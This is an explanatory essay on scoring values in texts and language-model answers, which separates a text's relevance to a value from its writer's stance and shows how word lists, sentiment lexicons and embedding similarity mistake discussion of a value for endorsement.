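# Telling what a text discusses from what it endorses when measuring values

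## What a value score is meant to measure

In psychology, a value is a broad aim or standard, such as tradition or security, by which people judge actions and choices. A value score is a number or label that a researcher gives a text to record the values in it. Researchers score the answers of language models (the systems behind chatbots), the documents developers train them on, and texts people write, from party manifestos to blog posts. They mostly do this by machine because the collections contain thousands or millions of texts.

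A text can discuss a value without endorsing it. The writers of a parish newsletter and the members of an atheist forum both write a lot about religious custom. If a researcher counts how often the subject comes up, both groups get a high score for tradition, and anyone who treats that score as a measure of what the groups care about will be wrong about the atheists. Before researchers can say how often scoring methods produce this error, they have to define what the score should capture.

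### Two lists of values

Most scorers take their list of values from psychology, usually from Shalom Schwartz. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Honesty counts as a value because it applies at work, in sport and among friends. A view on one tax bill is only an attitude, which might reflect any of several values.

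Schwartz's ten basic values are self-direction (independent thought and choice), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control), security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms), tradition (respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). A later version splits them into 19. The values are arranged in a circle, where neighbors are compatible and opposites conflict. For example, someone who chases novelty tends to neglect old customs. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz distinguishes the neighboring values of conformity and tradition by what a person defers to: people such as parents, teachers and bosses for conformity, and customs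 and ideas set down in the past for tradition.

The other common list comes from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed to explain why moralities differ so much between cultures yet still share themes. The list originally had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution), which makes six.

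Psychologists measure how far people hold the values on either list with questionnaires, which mostly avoid confusing discussion of a value with endorsement of it. For the European Social Survey, interviewers describe a person and ask respondents how much that person is like them, on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". GESIS, a German social science institute, reproduces the tradition item, which describes a person who tries to follow the customs of their religion or family. Everyone hears the same item, so only the respondent's position varies, whereas in free text the topic varies too. People may still claim to hold values they do not, but Schwartz responds with evidence that their stated priorities correlate with their behavior, including how they vote and what they study.

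The word "relevance" means something different for texts than it does in the older moral foundations questionnaire. In the part of the questionnaire headed "relevance", people report their own priorities by saying how much various concerns matter to them when they decide whether something is right or wrong. A text's relevance, as defined below, is only a matter of topic.

### Who scores texts, and why

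Companies that build AI assistants want to know which values their models show in use. A student who asks for career advice will get an answer that leans towards financial security, personal fulfillment or family expectations, whether or not anyone designed it to. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for such leanings in 308,210 conversations between users and Anthropic's model Claude, and found 3,307 distinct values. They define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer, and they judge this from the answers alone. The statement that a model endorses a value can sensibly be read the same way, as meaning that the model's answers favor that value, which implies nothing about an inner conviction.

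Some audits require a score that shows whether a text supports or opposes a value. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, first asked models which values they would encourage when advising a user, then scored the advice the models wrote. If a model answers that it would encourage tradition but then advises the user to ignore the family's customs, it has contradicted itself. A score that records only whether tradition comes up in the advice would count this as consistent.

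The same question applies to training data. A language model learns from the documents it is trained on, so an auditor may want to know which values those documents favor before training starts. A collection with a lot of writing about obedience might contain mostly praise for it or mostly complaints about it, and a model could learn very different things from each.

The third use is the study of people. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, scored posts and comments from 11,616 communities on Reddit. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested how well a machine can count values in news articles and party manifestos. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, scored social media posts, partly for feeds that rank posts by the values in them. If such a feed promoted every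 post about equality, it would also promote attacks on equality.

### Relevance, stance and endorsement

*Relevance* is how much a text is about a given value, whichever side it takes. Borenstein and colleagues list the communities where each value is most prominent, and the list for tradition includes both r/religion and r/atheism, which is the right result for a measure of relevance.

*Stance* is whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards a named target. The target matters because someone who opposes a custom takes a stance against tradition, but not necessarily one for stimulation, even though the two values conflict in Schwartz's scheme.

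*Sentiment* is the overall positive or negative tone of a text, regardless of what that tone is directed at, and it is a poor guide to stance. "I'm heartbroken that they cancelled the harvest procession" has a negative tone but supports tradition. "Wonderful news, nobody has to sit through the harvest procession any more" has a positive tone but opposes tradition. "The harvest procession starts at ten" is about the same topic but has a neutral tone and takes no stance.

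*Mention* means quoting, reporting or discussing words rather than using them to speak in one's own voice. If a blogger reports that someone painted "Honor the old ways" on a barn, the slogan expresses support for tradition, but the blogger has not yet taken a position.

A text shows *endorsement* of a value when it is relevant to that value and expresses support for it from the person or model being measured. It is easy to overlook whose support the text expresses. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a blog post scored with a dictionary of value words. The dictionary matched "friendly" and "goal", but those words were about the blogger's deskmate. It also counted "money" towards power, although the blogger had only picked some up.

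Two numbers are enough to keep these ideas apart. Let R be the relevance of a text to a value, from 0 (nothing to do with it) to 1 (entirely about it). Let T be the stance of the author towards that value: −1 for opposition, 0 for neutrality and +1 for support. Then

endorsement = R × T

which runs from −1 to +1, with negative numbers standing for rejection. The formula is crude. T has no room for degrees, so "tradition has its uses" and "tradition is sacred" both get +1. The product is also zero for two quite different reasons, because the text is off the topic or because the author discusses the topic neutrally, and a careful scorer reports R and T as well as the product. Rakshit and colleagues, whose labels come close to this notation, keep a separate mark for values that are absent, though they merge it with the neutral label for some of their statistics.

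The central error, the *topic confound*, occurs when a scorer's output rises with R while T stays fixed at zero or below. The output should not rise in these cases, because endorsement stays at 0 for any R when T = 0 and falls as R grows when T = −1. At T = +1 the output should rise with R, so a researcher who tests a scorer only on supportive texts won't find the confound.

Many published scorers produce a *presence score*, which records only that a value appears in a text. For example, *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) instructs the language model to identify which Schwartz values "are present" in a sentence. Yeste and Rosso also work with presence. Their data mark whether a text presents a value as attained (fulfilled) or constrained (held back), but they merge the two marks, as the official evaluation for those data does. Keeping the marks separate would still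 not have given stance. One of their examples of concern for nature is a news report that underwater noise harms marine animals. It presumably presents the value as constrained, but it hardly argues against protecting nature.

A presence score is a fine measure of what people talk about, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of what they want. Loose definitions make this mistake easier. Epstein and colleagues define value expression as the extent to which a post expresses "attributes associated with a given value", and a reader could apply that to an attack on the value as well as to a defense of it.

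### Six sentences about tradition

The sentences below all concern the value of tradition, and most share most of their words. The values of R and T come from applying the definitions by hand, and T always refers to the writer of the sentence.

| | Sentence | R | T | R × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "We should keep the customs our grandparents handed down." | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | "We should drop the customs our grandparents handed down." | 1 | −1 | −1 |
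| C | "We should not keep the customs our grandparents handed down." | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | "The survey asked whether people keep the customs their grandparents handed down." | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | "'Keep the customs your grandparents handed down,' he said, and he was wrong." | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| F | "I still light the candles every Friday, as my mother did." | 0.8 | +1 | +0.8 |

A and B differ in one verb. Text retrieval researchers would call B a *hard negative* for A. A plainer name is a *matched opposing text*, meaning one that takes the opposite stance on the same topic. A and C are a *minimal pair*, two texts that differ only in the feature under test, here the word "not". B and C mean nearly the same thing, so a good scorer should give them nearly the same score.

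D is neutral because the writer reports a question without answering it. In E, the quoted man supports tradition and the writer rejects what he said, so T is −1 for the writer and would be +1 for the man. F contains no word like "custom" or "tradition", so a reader has to infer that the candles belong to a religious or family practice. R is a little lower for that reason, though 0.8 is a judgment call and 0.7 would do as well. A reader also has to infer the supporting stance from what the writer does, but this inference is fairly safe because the survey item on tradition describes keeping up a family's religious customs.

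Suppose these six sentences were a whole corpus. The average of R is 0.97, so tradition is the main subject. The average of R × T is −0.2, so on balance the writers mildly oppose it. Reporting 0.97 as their support for tradition would get the sign wrong.

Comparing D with "The survey asked whether people own a bicycle" also gives a quick check for the topic confound. T is 0 for both sentences, but R is 1 for D and about 0 for the survey sentence. A scorer that measures endorsement should give both a zero.

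### Scorers and how to grade them

The oldest kind of scorer uses a *lexicon*, a list of words treated as signs of a value or a tone, and counts how many of them a text contains. Newer methods often represent a text as an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that a computer can compare texts by distance or angle. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b, computed as a·b / (|a||b|). It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

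A *classifier* is a program that learns from labeled examples to assign labels to new texts. It usually produces a probability, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. The choice of threshold can greatly affect the results. The classifier that Yeste and Rosso tested found 39% too few value mentions with the default threshold and 28% too many with a threshold tuned for the usual benchmark score. A *judge* is a language model that a researcher prompts with definitions and asks to label or score a text.

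Researchers grade any of these by comparing the output with labels from human readers. For example, readers might say that 20 of 100 sentences support tradition, while a classifier flags 25 sentences, including 15 of those 20.

- *Precision* is the share of flagged sentences that are right: 15/25, or 0.60.
- *Recall* is the share of the true cases that the classifier found: 15/20, or 0.75.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.67, and it is low whenever either of them is low. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all the labels, so a rare value weighs as much as a common one.
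- *Cohen's kappa* is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. The classifier and the readers agree on 85 sentences, chance alone would give 65, and kappa is (85 − 65)/(100 − 65), or 0.57.
- *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots recall against the rate of false alarms, needs scores instead of yes-or-no labels. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

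Kappa is also the usual measure of agreement between human annotators, who often disagree when labeling values. In Borenstein and colleagues' study, two annotators who labeled Reddit posts for stance towards a value reached a kappa of 0.47 before discussing their differences. In Rakshit and colleagues' study, two annotators reached 0.81 on labels that combine presence and stance, and the judge reached about 0.62 against human labels. The texts and label sets differ, so the gap between 0.47 and 0.81 doesn't show that one team was more careful. Epstein and colleagues collected ratings from 1,079 people and found low agreement even on which values a post expresses. Their raters all saw concern for others in a post saying that not all disabilities are visible, but they split over whether it also expressed humility. Some of the error that studies attribute to machines is probably this kind of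 disagreement between people.

A good grade also means little until one knows what the human labels record. A scorer that marks all six sentences in the table as "tradition" has perfect precision and recall against labels for presence. Against labels for endorsement, where only A and F count as true cases, recall is still 1, but precision drops to 0.33, F1 to 0.5 and kappa to 0. If the scorer outputs R itself, its ranking for endorsement is worse than guessing. A ties with the four sentences that do not endorse tradition and F comes below all of them, so the AUC is 0.25 with ties counted as half.

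## Counting value words and mentions

For each value, a lexicon scorer counts the words in a text that appear on that value's list. The researcher then divides by the length of the text, so that longer texts don't automatically score higher, and averages the results over everything an author wrote or over a whole corpus. The method takes little enough computation to run on billions of posts, and anyone can check which words produced a text's score. But the count doesn't capture what the writer says with those words.

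A list for tradition with only two entries, custom\* and grandparent\*, is enough to show the problem. The asterisk means that any ending counts, so "customs" and "grandparents" both match. Applied to the six sentences about tradition, the list gives these scores:

| | What the writer does | Hits / words | Score | Endorsement (R × T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wants to keep the customs | 2 / 9 | 0.22 | +1 |
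| B | Wants to drop the customs | 2 / 9 | 0.22 | −1 |
| C | Says we should not keep them | 2 / 10 | 0.20 | −1 |
| D | Reports a survey question | 2 / 12 | 0.17 | 0 |
| E | Quotes a defender of customs and disagrees | 2 / 13 | 0.15 | −1 |
| F | Still lights the Friday candles | 0 / 11 | 0 | +0.8 |

B rejects tradition but ties with A for the top score. C, D and E score a little lower than A only because they are longer. F is a sincere endorsement but scores zero because the writer mentions candles and a mother instead of customs. The list has an AUC of 0.44 for detecting endorsement, which is slightly worse than guessing.

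Adding candle\* to the list would catch F, but it would also catch descriptions of birthday parties, just as custom\* already catches complaints about customer service. No list of tradition words can separate A from B, because the two sentences differ only in "keep" and "drop", which have nothing to do with tradition.

### How researchers build the lists

In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues compiled 1,068 words for Schwartz's ten values, including 109 for tradition. They took candidate words from a published map of value terms, Schwartz's questionnaires and the 20,000 most common words on the web. At least two experts assigned each candidate to a value or rejected it, leaving 2,570 words. They then ran factor analysis, which finds groups of words whose counts rise and fall together, on corpora of fiction, personal blogs, political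 blogs and essays. They kept a word if it grouped with the other words for its value in at least two of the four corpora.

This last step gives each list a coherent topic but can't sort words by stance. For example, "church" and "prayer" occur together both in sermons and in attacks on sermons.

To score a text, Ponizovskiy and colleagues compute the rate of words for each value and subtract the rate of all value words. They do this because Schwartz's theory is about which values a person ranks above others, and a raw rate would also reflect how much the person talks about values in general. They say the list detects references to values. They count both "safe" and "dangerous" toward security because they expect people who care about security to use both words more often.

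The best-known word lists for moral foundations come from Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek, whose *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) compared the moralities of the American left and right. Their Moral Foundations Dictionary has 325 entries, according to *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), and applying it is mostly simple matching. The entry venerat\*, for instance, adds one to the count for authority whenever "venerated" or "veneration" appears. If an entry belongs to several foundations, each of their counts goes up. Later versions have longer lists or use different judges. For one extended version, the developers replaced the experts with a crowd of ordinary readers, who highlighted the passages they found morally relevant.

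### Virtue and vice words

The moral dictionaries give each foundation a "virtue" list and a "vice" list, which can be mistaken for lists of words that support the foundation and words that oppose it. For authority, the second edition of the dictionary has virtue words such as "respect", "obey" and "honor" and vice words such as "disrespect", "disobey" and "chaos", according to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025).

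The virtue and vice lists sort words by what they refer to, so using a vice word doesn't mean rejecting the foundation. *Quantifying moral foundations from various topics on Twitter conversations* (2016) describes virtue words as "foundation-supporting" and vice words as "foundation-violating". "Kill" is a vice word for care because killing violates care, but people who care a lot about others' suffering will use it often, usually to condemn killing. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), a collection of labeled comments, gives its human annotators similar definitions. An expression of virtue communicates that "good should happen" and an expression of vice that "bad should not happen", so a comment of either kind can uphold the foundation.

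Four short sentences about obedience show what happens if one subtracts vice hits from virtue hits:

| Sentence | Virtue hits − vice hits | Stance towards authority |
|---|---|---|
| "It is right to obey." | +1 | +1 |
| "It is cowardly to obey." | +1 | −1 |
| "It is shameful to disobey." | −1 | +1 |
| "It is brave to disobey." | −1 | −1 |

The difference gets the sign right in two cases out of four, which is no better than chance. The method may do better on real texts, since people probably use the word "obey" more often to praise obedience than to mock it. But this tendency depends on the writer and the topic, so a researcher has to check it for each corpus.

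Many researchers avoid the temptation to read the counts as positions by merging the lists. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* merges them into five counts per document, one for each foundation. Ponizovskiy and colleagues did the same when comparing the moral dictionary with their own. Merging seems right to cautious researchers because the result is plainly a presence score, which people are unlikely to mistake for a position.

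### When frequency shows priority

The best argument for counting value words is that people talk more about what they care about, as parents do about their children. Ponizovskiy and colleagues base their dictionary on this assumption. They can also appeal to Schwartz's theory, in which most people find all ten values desirable and differ mainly in how they rank them. If hardly anyone opposes a value, almost every mention comes from somebody who holds it to some degree, and the number of mentions might well indicate how strongly they hold it.

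The notation for relevance and stance makes it possible to say exactly what this argument needs. Let R be the average relevance of an author's texts to a value. Let p be the share of that relevance that comes with support and q the share that comes with opposition, with neutral reporting making up the rest. Then the author's average endorsement is

R × (p − q)

At best, a word count estimates R, the rate at which an author mentions a value. It ranks authors correctly by endorsement if p − q, the share of mentions that endorse the value minus the share that reject it, is positive and about the same for all of them. Suppose a churchgoer mentions faith at a rate of R = 0.02 with p − q = 0.8, while a regular on an atheist forum has R = 0.04 and p − q = −0.5. The forum regular's count is twice as high, but the endorsement scores, R(p − q), are +0.016 for the churchgoer and −0.02 for the forum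 regular.

The condition plausibly holds for diaries, personal essays and other first-person writing about values that few people reject, such as care for one's family. Sermons are also a fairly good case, since preachers mostly speak for themselves. One of the four studies by Graham, Haidt and Nosek counted moral words in sermons. Across the four studies, liberals relied more on care and fairness than on the other three moral foundations, while conservatives drew on all five more evenly.

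In political argument the condition is much less plausible, because each side spends a lot of time on the other side's themes. Wang and Inbar report that in State of the Union addresses, speeches in Congress and party platforms, the link between ideology and moral words was inconsistent and depended on which dictionary the researchers used. Ponizovskiy and colleagues found a similar problem in American party manifestos from 1960 to 2016. Republican manifestos contained more words for openness to change, the group of values that includes self-direction, than Democratic ones did, although Republican supporters tend to value openness less. They attribute this to Republicans using words like "freedom" and "liberty" to defend existing arrangements, for example on gun ownership. The condition also fits news poorly, because a crime reporter's job is to write about danger.

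The argument also holds only if writers choose their own topics, and language models usually don't. Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, prompted ChatGPT with items from a value questionnaire, definitions of values and the bare names of values, then scored its answers with a value dictionary. Any sensible answer to a prompt about tradition will contain words about tradition, whether or not it favors tradition. In such a design, high scores for the value in the prompt mainly show that the model stayed on the subject.

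### Value profiles and disagreement on Reddit

In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) studied whether people who disagree online hold different values. They replaced the dictionary with a trained classifier but still counted mentions, so they kept the same assumption. Their classifier was a version of BERT, a small language model that researchers can train for a particular labeling task. It found values much better than the Personal Values Dictionary did, with a macro-F1 of 0.79 against 0.57.

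But the team had trained the classifier only to find texts relevant to a value. One of their two training sets, ValueNet, labels the relation between a scenario and a value as 1, −1 or 0, and they merged 1 and −1 into a single class of relevant texts. They then ran the classifier over 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 Reddit users, added up each user's mentions of each value and divided by the user's total. They say they take these relative frequencies to indicate preferences.

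Suppose two users argue about immigration. One writes 60 posts in favor of security and 40 in favor of tradition, and the other writes 60 posts against the first user's idea of security and 40 against tradition. Counting mentions gives both the profile (0.6, 0.4), so their cosine similarity is 1, as if they agreed on everything. If each post counted with the sign of its stance, the profiles would be (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.6, −0.4), and the similarity would be −1.

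Van der Meer and colleagues compared the value profiles of pairs of users who had agreed or disagreed in five sets of discussions, using several similarity measures and minimum numbers of mentions. In most of the 100 tests, the evidence favored the hypothesis that profiles were equally similar in both groups. Six tests favored a link between different profiles and disagreement, five of them in discussions of Black Lives Matter, where profiles varied most. When the team replaced one profile in each pair with questionnaire results from 26 participants, most tests were inconclusive.

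The merged labels may not explain all of the null result. When the team read mismatched cases, they found thin profiles, purely factual exchanges and sarcasm that annotators had misread. People with the same values can also disagree about facts. Still, a profile that discards stance is an odd choice for studying disagreement. A rerun with signed mentions would show how much of the null result comes from discarding stance.

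### Agreement with surveys

If how often people mention a value shows how important it is to them, people who mention a value often should also rate it highly in a questionnaire. Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested this with two groups who had filled in Schwartz's value survey. One group had written essays about their values and their recent behavior, and the other had shared their Facebook posts. The table gives correlations for seven of the ten values.

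| Words counted | Same value in the survey, essays | Same value in the survey, Facebook | Survey value with the highest correlation, Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.31 | 0.16 | Tradition (0.16) |
| Universalism | 0.29 | 0.14 | Universalism (0.14) |
| Self-direction | 0.23 | 0.11 | Self-direction (0.11) |
| Benevolence | 0.18 | 0.07 | Tradition (0.17) |
| Conformity | 0.07 | −0.05 | Self-direction (0.17) |
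| Security | 0.00 | 0.02 | Self-direction (0.14) |
| Power | −0.02 | −0.04 | Self-direction (0.10) |

Seven of the ten values had a significant correlation with their own survey score in the essays, and six did on Facebook. The correlations are small. A correlation of 0.31 means that the word count accounts for about 10% of the variation in survey scores, and 0.10 means 1%. Ponizovskiy and colleagues point out that correlations between language and self-reports are typically between 0.1 and 0.2, so their dictionary does about as well as other text measures or somewhat better. It does much worse than ratings by people close to the person. After removing what most people's value rankings have in common, the word counts had a correlation with a person's own ranking of 0.20 in the essays and 0.10 on Facebook, compared with 0.66 for such ratings in an earlier study.

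I find the bottom three rows the most informative.

The Facebook users who wrote most about conformity tended to say they valued independence, and they rated tradition lower than others did (a correlation of −0.17). In the essays, words about power correlated with valuing self-direction (0.19) and universalism (0.15), but not with valuing power. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that people frown on talk of power, so only the independent-minded engage in it. It is at least as plausible that independent-minded people bring up rules and power to complain about them. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, but labeling a few hundred of the posts for stance probably would.

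Word frequency may be an unreliable measure even of values that nobody rejects. Few people oppose benevolence, or kindness to those close to them, yet benevolence words on Facebook tracked tradition and conformity better than benevolence. The benevolence word scores also correlated at 0.57 with a standard word list for family, so they may partly reflect who posts about relatives.

High reliability doesn't show that a score measures endorsement. Bloggers' raw tradition scores correlated at 0.79 from one year to the next, the highest of any value, but someone who argues with believers year after year would also get a stable score. Tradition scores also correlated at 0.79 with a word list for religion, roughly what one would expect from a measure of topic.

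Averages over large groups could be more accurate, because individual misreadings may cancel out. Havaldar, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Building Knowledge-Guided Lexica to Model Cultural Variation*, using 1.5 billion tweets from 6 million US users. They scored the 50 states on collectivism, which stresses the community over the individual, and compared the scores with four other measures: an older survey-based ranking, the share of households where old people live with children, religiosity, and favoritism towards one's own group.

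An expert in cultural psychology supplied the initial 15 words for collectivism, including "duties", "honor" and "obedience". The scores from these words correlated negatively with all four measures, at −0.20 on average, so states where people used the words more often were, if anything, less collectivist.

The team then repaired the list. They added words with similar embeddings, giving less weight to more distant ones, and removed any word, including "community" itself, whose use across counties didn't rise and fall with the rest of the list. The average correlation rose to 0.41. For individualism, the expert's words had worked from the start, with an average correlation of −0.51 before the repair and −0.53 after it. These correlations should be negative because the comparison measures are all about collectivism.

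The 0.41 is somewhat inflated, because Havaldar and colleagues chose their cutoffs to maximize agreement with the same four measures, and 50 states is a small sample. The result still shows that word counts can carry information about regions, but not that the list can tell support from rejection in any one tweet. A complaint about duties counts towards collectivism, so the state averages are reliable only if such complaints are rare or about equally common everywhere. The change from −0.20 to 0.41 also shows that an expert's sense of which words express a value isn't enough, because nobody would have known without outside data that the first list's scores ran in the wrong direction.

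### Adding a sentiment lexicon

Researchers usually try to fix this by adding a second list, of positive and negative words. They count a text that mentions tradition as support if its tone is positive and as opposition if its tone is negative. This fails on simple cases. It classifies the writer who was heartbroken about the cancelled harvest procession as an opponent of tradition. A tone list of "wonderful", "heartbroken" and "wrong" correctly marks sentence E in the table of six as negative, but it marks A and B as neutral because neither contains any of those words.

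Ponizovskiy and colleagues tried a version of the repair on their essays, adjusting for words such as "not", "very" and "but". The average correlation with the survey fell from 0.16 to 0.14. The correlations for power, security and conformity, which had been the lowest, rose slightly, but none got above 0.09. The researchers call the analysis preliminary, and it covers only one small corpus.

Researchers have run much larger tests on political text. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (Burnham, 2024) argues that "sentiment" mixes up emotional tone and opinion, and cites an experiment by two political scientists who separated them. They started from an analysis of 2.5 million tweets about the 2017 Women's March, a protest against the incoming Republican administration. The original researchers had scored the tweets with VADER, a sentiment lexicon for social media, and took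 the mostly positive tone as a sign of broad support.

The two political scientists labeled 20,000 of the tweets by hand, once for tone and once for stance towards the march, and trained a BERT classifier on the stance labels. It reached an F1 of 0.853 on tweets not used in training. On the original data, it measured considerably more support than VADER had. Many supporters wrote in anger or fear about the election result and losing rights. Tweets with negative language were more likely to express approval of the march than opposition to it.

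The error also weakened the link with ideology. The political scientists estimated how liberal or conservative 1,500 users were from the accounts they followed, and used this to predict each user's opinion of the march. Liberals were far more likely to approve when stance was labeled by hand. The relationship ran in the same direction with VADER scores but was much weaker, which made the march seem to have broader support across the political spectrum than it did.

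For example, suppose 95% of liberals and 5% of conservatives approve of something, and a scorer gets the stance backwards in 30% of texts from each group. Measured approval would be 68% among liberals and 32% among conservatives. The gap would shrink from 90 points to 36, even though the scorer isn't biased towards either side.

The same political scientists ran two more tests, which show how much the correlation between tone and stance depends on the corpus. The first used 7,146 answers mentioning Donald Trump from a survey that asked what in American politics made people proud, hopeful, angry or worried, and the correlation was 0.51. The second used tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the Supreme Court, when both sides were furious, and the correlation was 0.03. The table gives F1 scores. Lexicoder is a sentiment lexicon made for political texts, and a support vector machine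 is an older type of classifier that here uses word frequencies.

| Method | Trump, tone | Trump, stance | Kavanaugh, tone | Kavanaugh, stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicoder | 0.668 | 0.633 | 0.788 | near chance |
| VADER | 0.664 | 0.620 | 0.754 | near chance |
| Support vector machine trained on tone | 0.831 | 0.723 | 0.943 | near chance |
| BERT trained on tone | 0.875 | 0.724 | 0.954 | near chance |
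| Support vector machine trained on stance | – | 0.817 | – | 0.935 |
| BERT trained on stance | – | 0.854 | – | 0.938 |

On the Kavanaugh tweets, BERT trained on tone labels identified tone almost perfectly but was nearly useless for identifying stance. The much simpler support vector machine did very well at identifying stance when trained on stance labels. The choice of label therefore mattered far more than the choice of method. When the political scientists used the tone-trained BERT to relate ideology to support for Kavanaugh, the relationship disappeared, and hardly anyone of any political persuasion appeared to want him confirmed.

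Burnham found a milder version of the same problem in large language models. He asked GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B to label 2,390 tweets about politicians, with separate prompts for stance, emotional tone and "sentiment". For all three models, the stance prompt matched the human stance labels best, followed by the sentiment prompt and then the tone prompt. He estimates that sentiment labels used as a measure of opinion would be right at most about two-thirds of the time.

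## Embedding similarity and attempts to add direction to it

Researchers turned to embeddings partly to catch sentences that a lexicon misses, such as "I still light the candles every Friday, as my mother did". Developers train sentence-embedding models to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, whatever words they use. The candle sentence can score high for tradition because it resembles sentences about keeping up family customs. But a sentence about giving up family customs can also score high, because it resembles them too.

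### Scoring a text against a questionnaire

An early method, distributed dictionary representation, still uses a word list. The researcher averages the embeddings of the words on the list, averages the embeddings of the words in the text, and takes the cosine similarity of the two averages. Variants are still in use. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) applies one to narratives written by language models that stand in for particular people, and treats the similarity as how much a narrative expresses a psychological construct.

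Contextualized Construct Representation, or CCR, replaces the word list with a questionnaire. The psychologist Mohammad Atari and two colleagues introduced it in 2023. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Dead Minds*, adapted it to classical Chinese and describe five steps:

1. Choose a questionnaire for the value.
2. Put its items into the language of the texts. Chen and colleagues replaced the English items with quotations from historical works, which suit classical Chinese better than modern translations.
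3. Embed each item.
4. Embed the text.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between the text and each item.

The text's score is the average over the items. For a text D and a set Q of n items, with e( ) standing for the embedding,

score(D, Q) = (1/n) × Σ cos(e(D), e(q))

If all embeddings have length 1, this equals u · v, where u is the embedding of the text and v is the average of the item embeddings. The questionnaire therefore reduces to a single direction, and the score measures how far the text's embedding points in that direction.

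Unlike word lists, CCR doesn't require anyone to guess which words signal a value, and it uses whole sentences. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it beat the dictionary method on every task and GPT-4 prompting on most of them. It also seems to work well for some constructs. *From prediction to measurement* tested it for depression on three datasets covering 1,181 people, including clinical interviews and social media posts, and found strong validity. Depression is a favorable case, since people who write at length about feeling hopeless are mostly describing themselves, and few people write to argue against low mood.

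Values are harder to measure with CCR because it uses survey items without the respondents' answers, which supply the stance. An essay that amounts to answering "not like me at all" to an item about family customs can still resemble the item closely, because both are about the same topic.

*Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari, 2026) correctly describes the similarity as an estimate of a construct's relevance to a text.

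### Why opposites land close together

In the 1950s, linguists proposed the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) traces modern embeddings to this idea. The approach works well for synonyms, but it also gives opposites similar embeddings. People use "keep" and "drop" in the same arguments and next to the same nouns, so a model that learns from context gets little information that distinguishes them.

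Training for text retrieval adds to the problem. Developers usually show the model a query q, a matching document d⁺ and a batch of other documents, and adjust the model to reduce

loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, d)/τ) ]

Here the sum runs over all documents in the batch, including the matching one, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose the query is about a harvest procession and the other documents are about engines, tax forms and bread. The model can bring the loss close to zero by matching the subject alone. It would need to learn about stance only if the batch contained a document attacking the procession, which is unlikely in a randomly drawn batch.

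Fine-tuning an embedding model for psychology can also teach it topic rather than stance. Chen and colleagues trained their models on 21,539 paragraphs from 667 historical works whose titles name a moral topic, such as filial piety or utmost loyalty. They had no labels for the paragraphs, so they treated the similarity of two titles as the true similarity of the paragraphs under them. Training pulled together paragraphs with very similar titles (positive pairs) and pushed apart paragraphs with very different titles (negative pairs). A paragraph praising filial piety and one mocking it would count as a positive pair if they appeared under the same title. The team also tried choosing the most confusing negative pairs, but these were still paragraphs on different topics, so they could not teach the model about stance either.

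### What happens to reverse-keyed items

Questionnaires are a convenient way to test whether embeddings capture direction, because many contain *reverse-keyed items*, worded so that agreement means less of the trait. For extraversion, "I am the life of the party" is an ordinary item and "I don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed. People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, so the raw answers correlate negatively. If embeddings captured direction, the cosine similarity between the two items would also be negative.

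Yanitski and Westbury embedded a 50-item personality questionnaire with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large open model, and computed the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of items. All were positive, ranging from 0.394 to 0.938. The party item and "I don't talk a lot" had a similarity of 0.63. They think no similarities were negative because nearly all sentences share many features of ordinary language, which keep all embeddings pointing in broadly the same direction.

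Opposing statements about the same trait had an average similarity of 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 for statements about different traits. A researcher who sees a score of 0.58 therefore can't tell whether the second statement rejects the first or is about something else. The scores did differ somewhat between the two sides of a trait. All pairs from the same trait, opposing or not, averaged about 0.65, so statements on the same side scored higher than opposing ones.

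The models probably do worse on arguments about values than on these items, because someone who argues against a custom usually names it, whereas a person can describe being shy without mentioning parties. In the extreme case, opposing sentences differ only by a "not".

The phrasing of the items also mattered. When Yanitski and Westbury sorted the 50 items into five groups by similarity, one group consisted of ten reverse-keyed items from four different traits, including "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas". These items have little in common except that they describe a lack of something.

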